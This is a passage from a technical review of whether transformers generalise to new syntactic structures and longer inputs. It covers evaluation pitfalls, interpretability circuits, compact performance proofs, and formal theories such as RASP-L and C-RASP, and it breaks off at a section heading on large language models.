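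Plots are better when they show every run as a dot. A table can give the share of runs above a threshold and the average of those runs, as Zhao and colleagues do. Researchers should fix the threshold in advance. Its exact value hardly matters when the runs form two distinct groups, but otherwise thresholds of 50% and 90% could lead to very different conclusions.

### Choosing settings by the score on new structures

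Researchers usually try several configurations and report the best. If they choose it by its score on the new structures and then report that same score, the result will be too high. Suppose that 27 configurations each succeed in 20% of training runs, and that each gets five runs. There is an 80% chance that at least one configuration will succeed three times or more, and so appear to have a success rate of at least 60% when its true rate is 20%.

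Altabaa and colleagues state that their main graph shows the configuration that generalised furthest on each task. Training that configuration with new seeds would therefore probably give a lower average accuracy than the graph shows.

Choosing when to stop training causes the same problem. If accuracy on new structures fluctuates during training, reporting the highest value presents a temporary peak as the result.

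### Stopping by the score on familiar data

Selecting models only by their performance on familiar data avoids this bias, but it can make a model look worse than it is. *The Devil is in the Detail* (Csordás, Irie and Schmidhuber, 2021) showed this with COGS. Kim and Linzen's original procedure checked performance on familiar sentences every 500 steps and stopped training after five checks in a row without improvement. Models master those sentences quickly, so training ended early.

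When Csordás and colleagues switched off the stopping rule in the original code and changed nothing else, accuracy on the COGS test set rose from 35% to 65%. Their best model, trained for a fixed 50,000 steps and with other changes, reached 81%. In some of their runs, the stopping rule would have chosen a model with less than half the test accuracy reached by the end of training.

The experiment shows that the original score of 35% greatly understated what the same model could do after more training. It doesn't show that the original models had a hidden ability to handle new structures, because 18 of the 21 COGS categories are lexical, so a model could score 85.7% without getting a single structural sentence right.

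Accuracy on familiar data also didn't show which settings generalised best. Csordás and colleagues compared three ways of scaling word and position embeddings. All three scored 100% on familiar COGS sentences but averaged 62%, 78% and 80% on the generalisation test set. On SCAN commands with more than 26 actions, a standard transformer's median accuracy was 29%. It rose to 61% with relative positions, and to 100% when all layers also shared parameters.

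The loss, the error measure that training minimises, can be misleading too. On COGS and on the film questions from Keysers and colleagues' study, the loss on the test set rose during training, and so did accuracy. This can happen if a model becomes more confident in its remaining mistakes. Stopping training at the lowest loss would then produce a less accurate model.

### A second set of new structures

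One remedy is to divide the held-out structures into two sets, using one to choose settings and stopping points and the other only for the final score. Csordás and colleagues recommended this in 2021 because COGS and SCAN had no such division. Their own analysis had to use the COGS test set, so their best score may be slightly too high.

Valle and Reid's bracket experiments follow this approach, with separate validation and test depths that are both absent from training. They searched for good settings with the first seed only, then used those settings for all ten. This saves a lot of computation but may favour the first seed, so it would be useful to report the average without that seed.

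The validation set and the final test set must differ in structure. If both contain sentences with five nested phrases, choosing a model by its validation score will still favour models that happen to do well at that depth. Csordás and colleagues suggest making the final test harder than the validation set, for example with longer inputs, or developing a method on some datasets and testing it on others that pose the same problem.

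A model chosen because it does well on one kind of novel input may still do badly on another. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) tested fine-tuned language models on several datasets that differed from their training data. Every model did poorly on at least one of them, and a 30-billion-parameter model scored 86.0% on one dataset and 49.7% on another. A validation set of deeper sentences may therefore poorly predict which model will handle phrases in new positions.

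## Can looking inside the model settle the question?

More test items and training runs cannot show how a model handles structures that nobody tested. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to predict this by working out what a trained network computes. If they could show that a model finds the subject of a sentence by a procedure that works for any subject, they would not have to test every kind of subject.

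In *Assign and Add*, Exoo, Bietti and Sous (2026) come close to this for one part of a small task. They trained a two-layer transformer on inputs such as "c=1, b=17, a=42, b+19=?", where sums wrap round to 0 after 58. In training, they left out about 30% of the number pairs and never put certain variables first or certain others second in the sum. The model got 99.4% right on the missing pairs and 99.6% right when variables appeared in positions they hadn't occupied in training.

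Attention retrieves the two numbers, looking up a variable's value if necessary, and a later step adds them. This step receives almost the same input whether a number came from a variable or was written in the sum itself, so Exoo and colleagues could test it separately on all 3,481 pairs of numbers. It got all but two right. That test covers the addition in every possible input, as long as attention always delivers the right numbers, which they checked only on samples. They also found that attention reads the sum from two fixed positions, where it always appeared in training, so the model would probably fail if the sum appeared elsewhere.

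### How researchers find a circuit

A circuit is a set of components in a network that together carry out a task. One way to find a circuit is ablation, which means disabling a component, for example by replacing its output with an average, and seeing which answers change. Another is activation patching, in which the researcher runs the model on two inputs and copies a component's output from the first run into the second. If the second run's answer changes to match the first input, that component carries information the answer depends on.

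A third tool, the probe, is a simple program trained to read a property, such as a word's position, from the model's internal values. A probe can show that the information is there, but not that the model uses it. Researchers reverse-engineer a circuit by combining such evidence into a description of what each component does.

### A circuit for applying new functions

Tang, Lake and Jazayeri (2026), in *Circuit explained*, looked inside a model similar to Lake and Baroni's. Each input defines a few colour words and functions and ends with a question. For example, A means red, B means blue, D means pink, and "B S D" means "pink blue pink". So S gives its second argument, then its first, then its second again, and the answer to "A S B" is "blue red blue".

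The model had two encoder layers, which process the input, and two decoder layers, which write the answer. After training on 10,000 such inputs, it got 94% right on 2,000 new ones. A colour word or function in the test might have had the same meaning in some training input, but the whole combination was new.

Tang and colleagues worked backwards from the output, ablating attention heads (the separate units that make up an attention layer). They found a three-step circuit.

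1. It translates the example into positions. In "B S D", B is first and D is third, so "pink blue pink" becomes 3, 1, 3.
2. It assigns positions to the colours in the question. In "A S B", red gets position 1 and blue gets position 3.
3. It writes the colours in the order 3, 1, 3, which gives "blue red blue".

These steps do not depend on which colours are involved, and they work for every function of this type. To test the account, Tang and colleagues swapped the position information of the two colour words in the question, which should make the model confuse red with blue. The main output head shifted its attention to the other colour, and shuffling positions at random did not have this effect. But accuracy fell only from 94% to 76%. They explain that other heads do similar work, and removing any single head made little difference. The experiment is good evidence that the circuit contributes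 to the answers, but a full explanation would have to include those other heads, which might behave differently on new inputs.

Tang and colleagues analysed only one model in full. They found a similar circuit in a second model, which had more layers and fewer heads per layer, and handled functions with up to five arguments. Two models are too few to show how often training produces this circuit.

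The circuit also has a narrow range. When Tang and colleagues wrote "S A B" instead of "A S B", accuracy fell to chance, because the function symbol had always come second in training. The model can apply new functions to new colours in a familiar arrangement, but not in this new one. They learned this from an ordinary test, even though they already had a detailed account of the circuit.

### Explaining failures, and a success

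An earlier study, *Can Transformers Learn to Solve Problems Recursively?* (2023), used a reconstructed algorithm to explain a model's mistakes. One task was to add 1 to a binary number. In 1011 + 1 = 1100, the 1s at the end become 0s and the 0 before them becomes a 1.

The researchers altered digits and position information while the model was writing its answer, and inferred its method from what it did next. The model copied the digits before the last 0, wrote a 1, and filled the remaining places with zeros. This works for 1011 but not for 111, which has no 0 to replace and needs an extra digit in its answer, 1000. The model failed on every number made only of 1s. In one setting, 91% of all its errors were answers with one 0 too few, which is the error this method would produce. The paper describes this as predicting 91% of the failures, but the figure measures how many of the errors took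 this form.

The training data included binary numbers made up only of ones, but they were rare. The largest training set, the numbers from 1 to 131,072, contains 17 of them. In a follow-up paper, *Transformer-Based Models Are Not Yet Perfect At Learning to Emulate Structural Recursion*, Zhang, Tigges and colleagues (2024) also conclude that the models learn shortcuts that fail on under-represented cases.

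The 2023 study did include new structures in another task, listing the labels in a tree whose shape never occurred in training. The models succeeded when each label had to come before those on the branches below it, but failed completely when it had to come between those on its left and right branches. The input already gives the labels in the first order, and attention patterns suggest that the models simply copied them and skipped the brackets. Copying works for a tree of any shape, so the models did generalise to new shapes, but their success is not evidence that they can follow a tree's branches.

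Researchers can sometimes test a suspected shortcut directly, without reconstructing the whole algorithm. Kawata and colleagues checked for copying from the halfway position, and Shintani checked for the carry flag.

### Three doubts about circuits

A circuit found in one model may be absent from another, because training can produce different algorithms for the same task. In the binary task, the attention pattern typical of the reconstructed method appeared at a higher learning rate but not at a lower one. When training contained only short carries, the model trained at the lower rate did much worse on the test, although both models had learned the training data almost perfectly. The best-known example of a task with several learned algorithms is modular addition, the wrap-around addition in Exoo and colleagues' task. Zhong and colleagues found in 2023 that networks can learn it in more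 than one way, depending on their design and settings.

Different teams of researchers can also explain the same behaviour differently in a single kind of network, as *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) describes for networks trained on group operations, a generalisation of modular addition. Even a convincing explanation can be incomplete. According to *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024), an influential 2023 analysis gave an understandable algorithm for modular addition but did not explain how one of the network's main components carried out its part.

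The second doubt is whether a circuit found on familiar inputs also explains how the model handles new ones. Suppose researchers ablate a head on familiar sentences, see no change, and leave it out of the circuit. The head may still respond to a phrase in an unfamiliar place and cause a wrong answer. Testing more familiar sentences can't rule this out.

The third is that a model may represent the parts of a new structure correctly and still give the wrong answer. Kobayashi, Schug and colleagues (2024), in *When can transformers compositionally generalize in-context?*, built tasks by mixing six basic modules in different proportions. A transformer saw examples of a task and had to predict the output for another input. On combinations of modules that were absent from training, it predicted poorly, even though a probe could still read the proportions from its internal values. A version that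 had to pass a summary of the task to a separate network, which then made the prediction, succeeded on the new combinations. The ordinary transformer had identified the new tasks but had not learned to use that information.

#### Does good representation usually mean good behaviour?

Three of the same researchers later found a much closer connection in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization* (Redhardt, Akram and Schug, 2025), where they trained mostly simpler networks without attention on similar tasks. The better a probe could read the modules from a network's internal values, the better the network did on new combinations. Among networks that received the proportions directly as input, those that failed had lost this information in their later layers. *Representational Homomorphism Predicts and Improves Compositional Generalization In Transformer Language Model* (2026) measured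 how systematically a model builds the representation of a phrase from those of its parts, and found that this also predicted accuracy on new combinations. In experiments with noisy training data, the measure explained 73% of the variation in accuracy.

These correlations make probes useful for finding models that are likely to generalise. But Kobayashi and colleagues' counterexample still holds, so a successful probe can't establish that a particular model will give the right answers.

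McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, suggest another way a network can have orderly internal representations and still fail to generalise. They found that many networks represent a sentence approximately as a set of words paired with roles, such as "cats" with "subject". By editing these pairs, they could make a model treat "the clever doctor helped the lawyer" as if the lawyer were the clever one. But a network may develop these representations only for the combinations it meets in training. McCoy and colleagues compare this to a table of word meanings in which "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives "queen". If "queen" never occurred in training, its entry would be arbitrary and the sum would fail, even if the rest of the table was orderly.

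One of their own results needs careful interpretation for this reason. Their method could reconstruct representations of sentences with "scientist" as the subject after being fitted only to sentences with the word in other roles. That combination was new to the method, but it was certainly in the large language models' training data. The result therefore shows that the models' representations are systematic, but it doesn't show that the models can handle combinations absent from their training.

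### Turning an explanation into a guarantee

The best reply to these doubts is to derive a performance guarantee from the explanation and have a computer check it. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) did this for transformers that output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The task has about 16.8 million possible inputs, few enough to test them all for comparison.

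These one-layer models give each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, and they copy what they attend to. The order of the numbers hardly matters. Gross and colleagues used these facts to write programs that calculate a minimum accuracy from a model's parameters. One program checks only inputs with at most three different numbers, and a mathematical argument extends the result to all other inputs. The table gives averages over 151 models, each trained with a different seed.

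| What the proof uses | Guaranteed accuracy | Calculations needed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the mechanism (every input tested) | 99.92% | 140 trillion |
| The separate paths through the model, and the small effect of order | 95.31% | 34 million |
| More of the mechanism | 70.2% | 2 million |

The second proof needs about four million times fewer calculations than testing every input, and the guarantee drops by less than five points. The third needs even fewer calculations, but its guarantee is much weaker. The models are equally accurate in every row, but the guarantee drops because the explanation does not fit the model perfectly, and the proof has to allow for the largest error that the unexplained part could cause. In larger models, these worst cases can add up across components until the guarantee is worthless, even if the actual errors are small.

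This worst-case assumption removes the doubt about heads that seem inactive, because the proof allows for anything they could do on the inputs it covers. The method also handles differences between models, because the program runs on each model's own parameters. A model with a different algorithm would get a guarantee that is low but still valid. The method can also be used to compare rival explanations. According to the account of it in *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), a good explanation should give a guarantee that is close to the true accuracy and takes little computation to prove.

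Researchers have since produced proofs for modular addition and other group operations. The main difficulty is that someone has to work out each proof by hand. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) calls this the key obstacle to doing this for larger models and explores whether a tool that automatically finds features across a network's layers could help.

None of these proofs covers a new structure in the sense of the cake test. Gross and colleagues' models can only take inputs of the length they were trained on, so a guarantee for four numbers doesn't extend to five. The guarantee also covers only average performance, so a model could still make errors on rare inputs. A claim about a particular structure therefore needs a guarantee for inputs with that structure.

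### What an argument about unseen structures needs

Suppose researchers want to show that a transformer passes the cake test because it finds the subject by skipping any noun that follows a preposition, as Bruns's handwritten program does. They would first have to state which sentences the claim covers and show that the procedure finds the subject correctly in all of them. It works for "The cake on the table burned", but not for "A dog eating a bone saw a cat", because "bone" does not follow a preposition and so is not skipped.

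The researchers would then have to show that the model still follows this procedure when the phrase is in the subject. In the original training data, prepositions occur only after the verb, so the heads that detect them might not work at the beginning of a sentence. The researchers can test this by intervening on the new sentences. If they remove the signal that marks "on" as a preposition, the model should answer that the table burned. Correctly predicting that specific mistake would be much stronger evidence than a general fall in accuracy.

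The rest of the network could also affect the answers. Ideally, researchers would prove a limit on how much it could interfere on any sentence the claim covers. Without such a proof, they could ablate everything outside the circuit on a sample of the new sentences and check that the answers stay the same. Their conclusion would still rest partly on sampling, but they would be sampling a few well-defined steps. Some of these steps may have so few possible inputs that researchers can test them all, as Exoo and colleagues did with addition.

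This evidence would support a claim about one trained model. To support a claim about the training recipe, the researchers would have to repeat at least the decisive intervention on models trained with other seeds.

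## Can theory predict which new structures a transformer will handle?

An intervention can show why a model succeeds or fails only after training, but a theory might predict the outcome from the rule alone. That would require knowing whether any setting of a transformer's parameters computes the rule on every input, whether training finds such a setting, and how much data that takes. Theorists know most about whether such a setting exists. Their results mainly concern inputs longer than those in training, so they apply to new structures only when a rule that works at every length must also work for every arrangement, as with the rule for correctly nested brackets.

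### The RASP-L conjecture

Some programs in RASP, the language of Bruns's handwritten solution to the cake test, are very hard for transformers to learn. Zhou, Bradley and colleagues therefore defined a restricted version, RASP-L, in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023). (This is a different Zhou from the one in the study on 100-digit addition.) RASP-L programs have no loops and use only small whole numbers. They can compare two positions or step to a neighbouring one, but they cannot, for example, halve a position number.

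The conjecture is that a transformer that has mastered its training data will probably handle longer inputs under three conditions:

1. A single transformer can work out the correct next token at every input length.
2. A short RASP-L program can do the same.
3. The training data are varied enough that no shorter program fits them and then fails on longer inputs.

The third condition may also explain the cake test. The nearest-noun rule is simpler than the intended rule and fits the COGS training set, so a learner that prefers short programs should choose it. Kawata and colleagues' copying task fits this idea too. With one gap size, "copy the token four places back" is a very short program, but with many gap sizes the shortcut becomes a long list of cases, and their models learned the induction head instead.

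Zhou and colleagues wrote short programs for counting from one number to another, finding the most frequent symbol, sorting, and copying strings without repeated symbols. Transformers generalised well on all four tasks. Counting models trained on sequences of up to 60 tokens were almost perfect up to 150, though models trained on a single length did not generalise at all. The team found no short program for parity, addition, or copying strings with repeated symbols, and models failed on longer inputs in all three.

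The more convincing evidence comes from changing a task's format. Writing sums with the ones digit first, and marking which digits belong together, lets a short program do the addition. Most models then added 50-digit numbers perfectly after training on sums of just over 40 digits. When the task was to find the most frequent symbol, adding intermediate steps that look helpful to a person required a longer program and lowered accuracy.

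A weakness of the conjecture is that the researchers called a task "hard" only because they could not think of a short RASP-L program for it. They had not defined RASP-L precisely enough for anyone to prove that no such program exists.

### Checking brackets by counting

Yang and Chiang (2024) introduced C-RASP, a precisely defined programming language, in *Counting Like Transformers*. In its basic form, information can move between positions only by counting: each position can count how many positions up to and including itself have some property. Attention can do this by giving all those positions equal weight, which yields the fraction that have the property. Yang and Chiang proved that every C-RASP program corresponds to a transformer that works on inputs of any length.

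Their program for one kind of bracket has seven lines. The table shows each line's output as the program reads `())(`, which is not correctly nested.

| Line | After `(` | After `()` | After `())` | After `())(` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening brackets so far | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Closing brackets so far | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Violation: more closing than opening | no | no | yes | no |
| Violations so far | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
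| Matched: no violations so far | yes | yes | no | no |
| Balanced: equal numbers of both | no | yes | no | yes |
| Correct: matched and balanced | no | yes | no | no |

The last entry in the bottom row is the program's answer. The program is correct for every arrangement of these brackets at any depth, so a transformer that learned it from short strings would also handle new structures.

Counting alone cannot check whether a string with two kinds of bracket is nested correctly. In `([)]`, each kind is balanced by itself, but the two kinds cross. C-RASP has no program that recognises correct nesting of two kinds of bracket at unlimited depth.

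### A guarantee for an idealised learner

A C-RASP program shows that a suitable transformer exists, but not that training will find it. *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) proves a guarantee about learning, but for an idealised procedure. For each length n, the procedure starts with transformers that can read up to n tokens, keeps those that give the right output for every input of up to n/2 tokens, and picks one with nearly the lowest complexity. Complexity includes the number of layers and attention heads, the numerical precision, the size of the parameters, and how strongly attention links distant positions regardless of what they contain.

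If a C-RASP program solves the task, then once n is large enough, a learner trained on inputs of up to n/2 tokens always chooses an algorithm that is correct on all inputs of up to n tokens. The limit on complexity leaves finitely many algorithms to choose from. Each wrong algorithm makes a mistake at some length, and the learner discards it once the training inputs are that long, so eventually only correct algorithms remain.

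The theorem does not give the length at which this happens. It also assumes that the learner sees every shorter input and finds an almost optimal solution, whereas real training uses only a sample of those inputs and may not find such a solution. When a task has no C-RASP program, the theorem does not imply that the learner must fail on inputs twice as long.

Huang and colleagues also tested the theory on 17 simple formal languages. They used an extended C-RASP that can refer to nearby positions or to a repeating pattern of positions, as models with learned position values can. They found programs for 13 languages and proved that none exist for the other four. Models trained on strings of up to 50 symbols succeeded at lengths of 101 to 150 on the 13 languages and failed on the other four.

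One of the four languages consists of strings of a, b and e in which the last symbol other than e is b. A very simple machine can recognise these strings by remembering the latest a or b, but counting the symbols isn't enough to tell which came last. The result is impressive because the language would look easy by most other standards. The researchers searched for settings that worked on lengths up to 100, so the successes show what well-chosen settings can do.

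### Seven theories against the results

Altabaa and colleagues compared seven theories, including C-RASP, with the results of their own training runs. Most of the other theories model a transformer as a type of circuit or as a group of machines that exchange messages. The researchers worked out whether each task was easy or hard under a given theory, proving new results where necessary.

On length generalisation, C-RASP matched 13 of 16 outcomes, more than any other theory. The table shows where it was right and wrong.

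| | Some model generalised | No model generalised |
|---|---|---|
| **C-RASP predicts success** | All/any (are all, or any, of the bits 1?); majority; two tasks that depend on a few fixed positions; one kind of bracket, any depth | One kind of bracket, depth up to 4; two kinds of bracket, depth up to 4 |
| **C-RASP predicts failure** | One-hop induction | Parity; binary addition; two kinds of bracket, any depth; two-hop and three-hop induction; three graph tasks |

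The runner-up matched 10 of the 16 outcomes, the same number as a theory that always predicted failure would have matched, because the models failed on 10 tasks. C-RASP's lead over that baseline is also fragile. One of its correct predictions, for brackets at any depth, depends on the only run out of 135 that succeeded. If that run had failed, C-RASP would have matched 12 outcomes and the baseline 11. Several tasks are also variants of one another, so the outcomes are not independent. The comparison therefore supports C-RASP only moderately.

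#### Two wrong predictions of success

To limit brackets to a depth of four, a program only has to check that the opening brackets never outnumber the closing ones by more than four. Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026) give a six-line program for this in *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers*. Models learned the task at every length when trained on that length, so the task was not too hard for them, but none of the models trained on short strings succeeded on long ones.

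One possible reason is that attention computes proportions rather than counts. The difference between three and four open brackets is a smaller proportion of a longer string, so a decision boundary learned on short strings is wrong for longer ones. When nesting depth is unlimited, the model only has to tell whether any bracket is open, and that boundary stays at zero at any length. Altabaa and colleagues did not test this explanation.

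#### A wrong prediction of failure

Altabaa and colleagues prove that C-RASP has no program for one-hop induction, the task of finding what followed the last symbol's previous occurrence, but some of their models generalised on it. They attribute the mismatch to the theory's model of attention, in which a position can count symbols but cannot look for the ones that match its own content. For one family of look-up tasks, they prove that C-RASP programs must grow exponentially with the task's size, while a single ordinary attention head can solve the task with width that grows only linearly.

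The basic theory has this gap, but the extended version may not. Huang and colleagues show that C-RASP can express versions of the induction task if it can refer to the preceding position. The models that generalised on one-hop induction used relative positional encodings, which provide this kind of information. But in Huang and colleagues' main example, the model predicts each symbol in proportion to how often it has followed the current one, whereas one-hop induction requires finding the latest occurrence. It is therefore unclear whether the extended theory would have predicted the models' success.

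#### A right prediction for the wrong reason

C-RASP correctly predicts failure on parity because no C-RASP program computes it at every length. But the models failed even on strings of eight bits. With 65,536 training examples, accuracy on the training data was between 49.7% and 59.1% across five seeds, where guessing gives 50%. There are only 256 such strings, and a transformer that handles all of them certainly exists, so the lack of a program that works at every length cannot explain this failure.

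Altabaa and colleagues think a theory based on sensitivity is closer to the truth. Flipping any single bit changes the answer to a parity problem. When a task is this sensitive, small changes to the parameters destroy any solution, so training rarely finds one. This theory covers only 6 of the 16 tasks and correctly predicted the outcomes of five. C-RASP correctly predicted all six, but its better predictions don't show that it gives the right cause.

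Of the predictions made using C-RASP, eight of nine predictions of failure were right, but only five of seven predictions of success were. Predictions of success are generally riskier because they are right only if a solution exists and training finds it.

### Short programs that did not generalise

Cheng's thesis tested the RASP-L conjecture on tasks that nobody had picked by hand. A program combined RASP-L operations in many ways and kept the shortest version of each resulting task, which gave 1,382 tasks to choose from. Stopping errors did not explain most of the failures on longer strings, and the thesis concludes that the conjecture does not hold beyond carefully chosen tasks.

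But the conjecture is about programs that produce the next token, whereas Cheng's programs turn a whole input into a whole output. This difference matters for copying, which is trivial for a whole-output program because it just returns its input. A model that writes one token at a time has to find its place in the original string before each symbol. With only zeros and ones, the last few symbols usually occur in several places, so they don't identify a single position. Zhou and colleagues classed copying with repeated symbols as one of their three hard tasks, so their conjecture predicts failure here.

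Cheng's selection of tasks probably made such problems more common. At each level of complexity, Cheng chose up to 30 tasks with the most varied outputs, which usually depend on many separate positions. The code in the thesis's appendix also lets a position use information from later positions, which RASP-L forbids.

To test whether the models were losing their place in the strings, Cheng inserted different English words as landmarks. Similar landmarks had helped pretrained models with arithmetic in earlier work, but here accuracy stayed near zero, so losing their place may not be the models' only problem. The thesis shows that a short whole-output program predicts generalisation poorly, but it does not refute the conjecture in its original form. A fair test of that form would generate next-token programs automatically.

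### How much data would be enough?

Huang and colleagues' guarantee applies only if the training inputs are long enough. Yang and colleagues prove that no general method can calculate the required length from the size of a C-RASP program, even for programs that nest counts only two deep.

For programs up to a given size, such a method would give a length such that any two programs that ever disagree must disagree on some string up to that length. Comparing a program with one that rejects everything, on all strings up to that length, would then show whether the program accepts any string at all. But C-RASP programs can encode systems of equations such as x × y = z, so that a program accepts some string exactly when its equations have a solution in whole numbers. Mathematicians have proved that no procedure can decide whether such a solution exists for all these systems, so the method cannot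 exist.

The result concerns the worst programs of each size, so it does not mean that the training length for a particular task, such as checking brackets, is large or unknowable. For transformers with fixed numerical precision, Yang and colleagues do find a bound. Strings whose length is exponential in the size of the program are enough, and in the worst case at least one string of that length is necessary.

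#### Parity with a limit

*Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tries to resolve an apparent contradiction that arises from the lack of a bound. C-RASP cannot express parity in general, but it can express parity for strings with at most, say, 50 a's, because the program can list the allowed counts (0, 2, 4 and so on up to 50). C-RASP theory therefore predicts that transformers will succeed on this limited task, but they fail on it.

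They suggest that the required amount of data explains the difference. They prove that the number of training strings needed to guarantee success is at most exponential in the size of the program, improving on an earlier doubly exponential bound. Their proof uses compression. If two programs disagree, they disagree on some string with a short description, such as "a repeated a million times, then b", and there are far fewer short descriptions than long strings.

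To check whether a string has more than k a's, a program only needs to store the number k, so its size grows with the number of digits in k, and the bound on the amount of data needed grows only polynomially with k. The program for limited parity has a separate case for each allowed count, so its bound grows exponentially with k. If the bound doubled with each case, it would reach about 10¹⁵ strings at 50 cases. In the experiments, models generalised almost perfectly on the counting task and failed on limited parity at moderate values of k.

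The match is encouraging, but an upper bound cannot explain a failure, because it gives an amount of data that would certainly be enough, and much less might do. Zetzsche and colleagues acknowledge this about limited parity. The eight-bit experiment in Altabaa and colleagues' study is also hard to explain by a shortage of data, since 65,536 examples should include practically all 256 possible strings. For parity, at least part of the problem is that training fails to find a solution even when the data determine it.

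#### Longer strings or more of them

With a limited budget, a researcher can generate many short training strings or fewer long ones. Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026), in *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, derive a formula for this choice. It applies to fixed-precision transformers without positional encoding. For N random strings of up to K symbols, the error rate on longer strings is, with high probability, at most

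s/(s − 1) × B ÷ (N × a)

Here s is the number of different symbols, and B grows with the sizes of the model and the target transformer. The term a is the probability of at least C successes in K independent tries, each of which succeeds with probability 1/s. C is a length by which any two of the transformers in question will have disagreed, if they ever disagree.

If there are two symbols and C is 10, a is 1/1,024 for strings of 10 symbols. For strings of 20 symbols, a is 0.59, so the same guarantee needs about 1/600 as many strings. At 40 symbols, a is above 0.99, and lengthening the strings further brings almost no benefit. Long strings help because they are more likely to contain an event that separates the right rule from competing rules. The same reasoning suggests adding examples of informative structures, since random strings may rarely contain them. In an experiment that tested on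 strings five times as long as those in training, longer training strings could also make much better use of a fixed number of tokens.

The values of C that the theory guarantees are far too large to be practical. Any general bound must grow at least in proportion to the number of values that the model's numbers can take, which is about 65,000 for 16-bit numbers. But the models in Altabaa and colleagues' study generalised after training on sizes of at most 32. Henry and colleagues also analyse two kinds of learner that don't match how people train networks. One picks any transformer that fits the data, and the other draws parameters at random until the transformer fits.

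### Is structural generalisation impossible to learn?

Wei (2026), in *On the Computational Complexity of Structural Generalization*, argues that plain transformers can't learn structural generalisation. Wei considers a finite set of operations whose inputs and outputs come from a finite set of values, and expressions that nest these operations to any depth. Wei defines structural generalisation as evaluating every such expression correctly.

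The next step is to find a provably hard case. Wei uses English sentences built from "true", "false", "both … and", "either … or" and "it is not the case that". For example, "both true and it is not the case that false" is true. Working out whether such sentences are true is the same problem as evaluating Boolean formulas. This problem is among the hardest in NC1, a class of problems that circuits can solve if their depth grows with the logarithm of the input length.

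A transformer that answers directly has a fixed number of layers, and theorists have shown that it can solve only problems in another class, TC0. These are the problems that can be solved by circuits of fixed depth whose gates can check whether a sum exceeds a threshold. Most researchers believe that TC0 is smaller than NC1, but nobody has proved it. If they are right, no transformer that answers directly can evaluate Boolean formulas of every depth.

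Chain of thought, in which a transformer writes out intermediate steps, removes this limit on what transformers can compute. For that case, Wei relies on a 2026 paper by Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* proves that a task is still in TC0 if the vocabulary is finite and a C-RASP program can generate the steps. For tasks outside TC0, Huang and colleagues' idealised learner will therefore keep failing on some longer inputs, however long its training inputs become.

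#### What the argument covers

The argument is sound for the claim that a model computes a rule on all inputs, as long as TC0 and NC1 differ and real training is no better than the idealised learner. Wei's summary of the second result is too strong because it leaves out a condition. Kraus and colleagues prove failure only for some relation between training length and test length, and the test inputs might have to be vastly longer than the training inputs, so their theorem does not rule out success at twice the training length.

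The argument also does not apply to bounded depths. There are only finitely many expressions with at most 12 levels of nesting, and a circuit of fixed depth can handle any finite list. Wei accepts this and concludes that no benchmark score can show that a model has learned the rule. For the same reason, the theorem cannot explain a low score on any existing benchmark. This includes the original failures on the cake test, where the nesting is no deeper than in training and more varied training data raised accuracy to 92%.

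Wei replies that a grammatical rule has no natural depth limit, so there is no reason to stop at 12, the greatest depth in SLOG. That is a good reason to define the rule without a limit. But people struggle with three levels of some kinds of nesting, so if structural generalisation had to extend to any depth, their behaviour would not count either.

It is also unclear whether the argument applies to translation into logical form, which COGS and SLOG test. Evaluating "both true and false" means reducing it to a single value, while translating it might only mean writing "and(true, false)", which keeps the structure. The definition requires a finite set of values, but sentences of unlimited depth have infinitely many logical forms, so the two benchmarks don't fit it as it stands. Translation may still be as hard as evaluation, since it requires working out which words belong together. Wei lists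 the difficulty of each COGS and SLOG category as an open question.

This weakens Wei's explanation of why a parser with built-in linguistic structure beat the best transformer on SLOG, which is that the parser's designers supplied the part that transformers cannot learn. The designers did supply rules for combining meanings, which makes the comparison unequal, but nobody has shown that SLOG's sentences require anything outside TC0.

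#### How to get past the barrier

Kraus and colleagues also prove that the barrier disappears if the vocabulary can grow with the input. With the right format for the intermediate steps, their idealised learner can then learn to simulate any computer program, and the number of steps grows only in proportion to the program's running time.

The first is finding a particular place in the input. Each place has its own signpost token, which the model can repeat to refer to that place.

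The second is finding the current value of something that has changed several times. The latest entry holds this value, but counting cannot identify which entry is latest. The model therefore writes down both the old and new values for each change, such as "0 to 1". If there have been two changes from 0 to 1 and one from 1 to 0, the current value must be 1, whatever the order of the entries.

The researchers trained 25-million-parameter transformers on inputs of up to 30 symbols and tested them on up to 60. On parity, models that recorded changes reliably succeeded at twice the training length, where those using ordinary steps failed. In tracking the order of five objects, signposts extended success to about 1.7 times the training length, and adding recorded changes improved results further. Signposts also clearly improved accuracy on Boolean formulas, the problem at the centre of Wei's argument.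 The researchers reported results from the best three seeds, which they chose partly by accuracy on longer inputs, so the results show what the format makes possible but don't measure how reliably training succeeds.

Wei objects that an unlimited vocabulary breaks the requirement of finite means. In practice, every transformer has a maximum input length, and Kraus and colleagues point out that half as many signposts as that length is enough. A more serious limitation is that the signposts for Boolean formulas follow the order in which one would evaluate the formula's parts, so the input already contains some of the structure that the model would otherwise have to work out.

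## Do findings from small models hold for large language models?

Studies of small transformers trained from scratch often end with a remark about large language models, usually arguing that these will fail on the same kind of new input because they are transformers too. This follows only if the architecture causes the failure. The TC0 results, for example, apply to a transformer of any size that answers directly. But if a small model fails because training did not find a solution, or because its training data fitted two rules, a larger model trained on different data may well succeed.

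Small and large models also differ in more than size. A small model is trained on one task, often in a single format, while a large model's training text includes arithmetic lessons, program code and explanations of how to match brackets. A small model usually gets one token per symbol, while a large one may read several digits as a single token. Developers train large models further to follow instructions, and many of these models can write out intermediate steps in ordinary language before they answer. Valle and Reid's tiny models also wrote steps, but only in the one form their training data contained.

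### The same tasks for both

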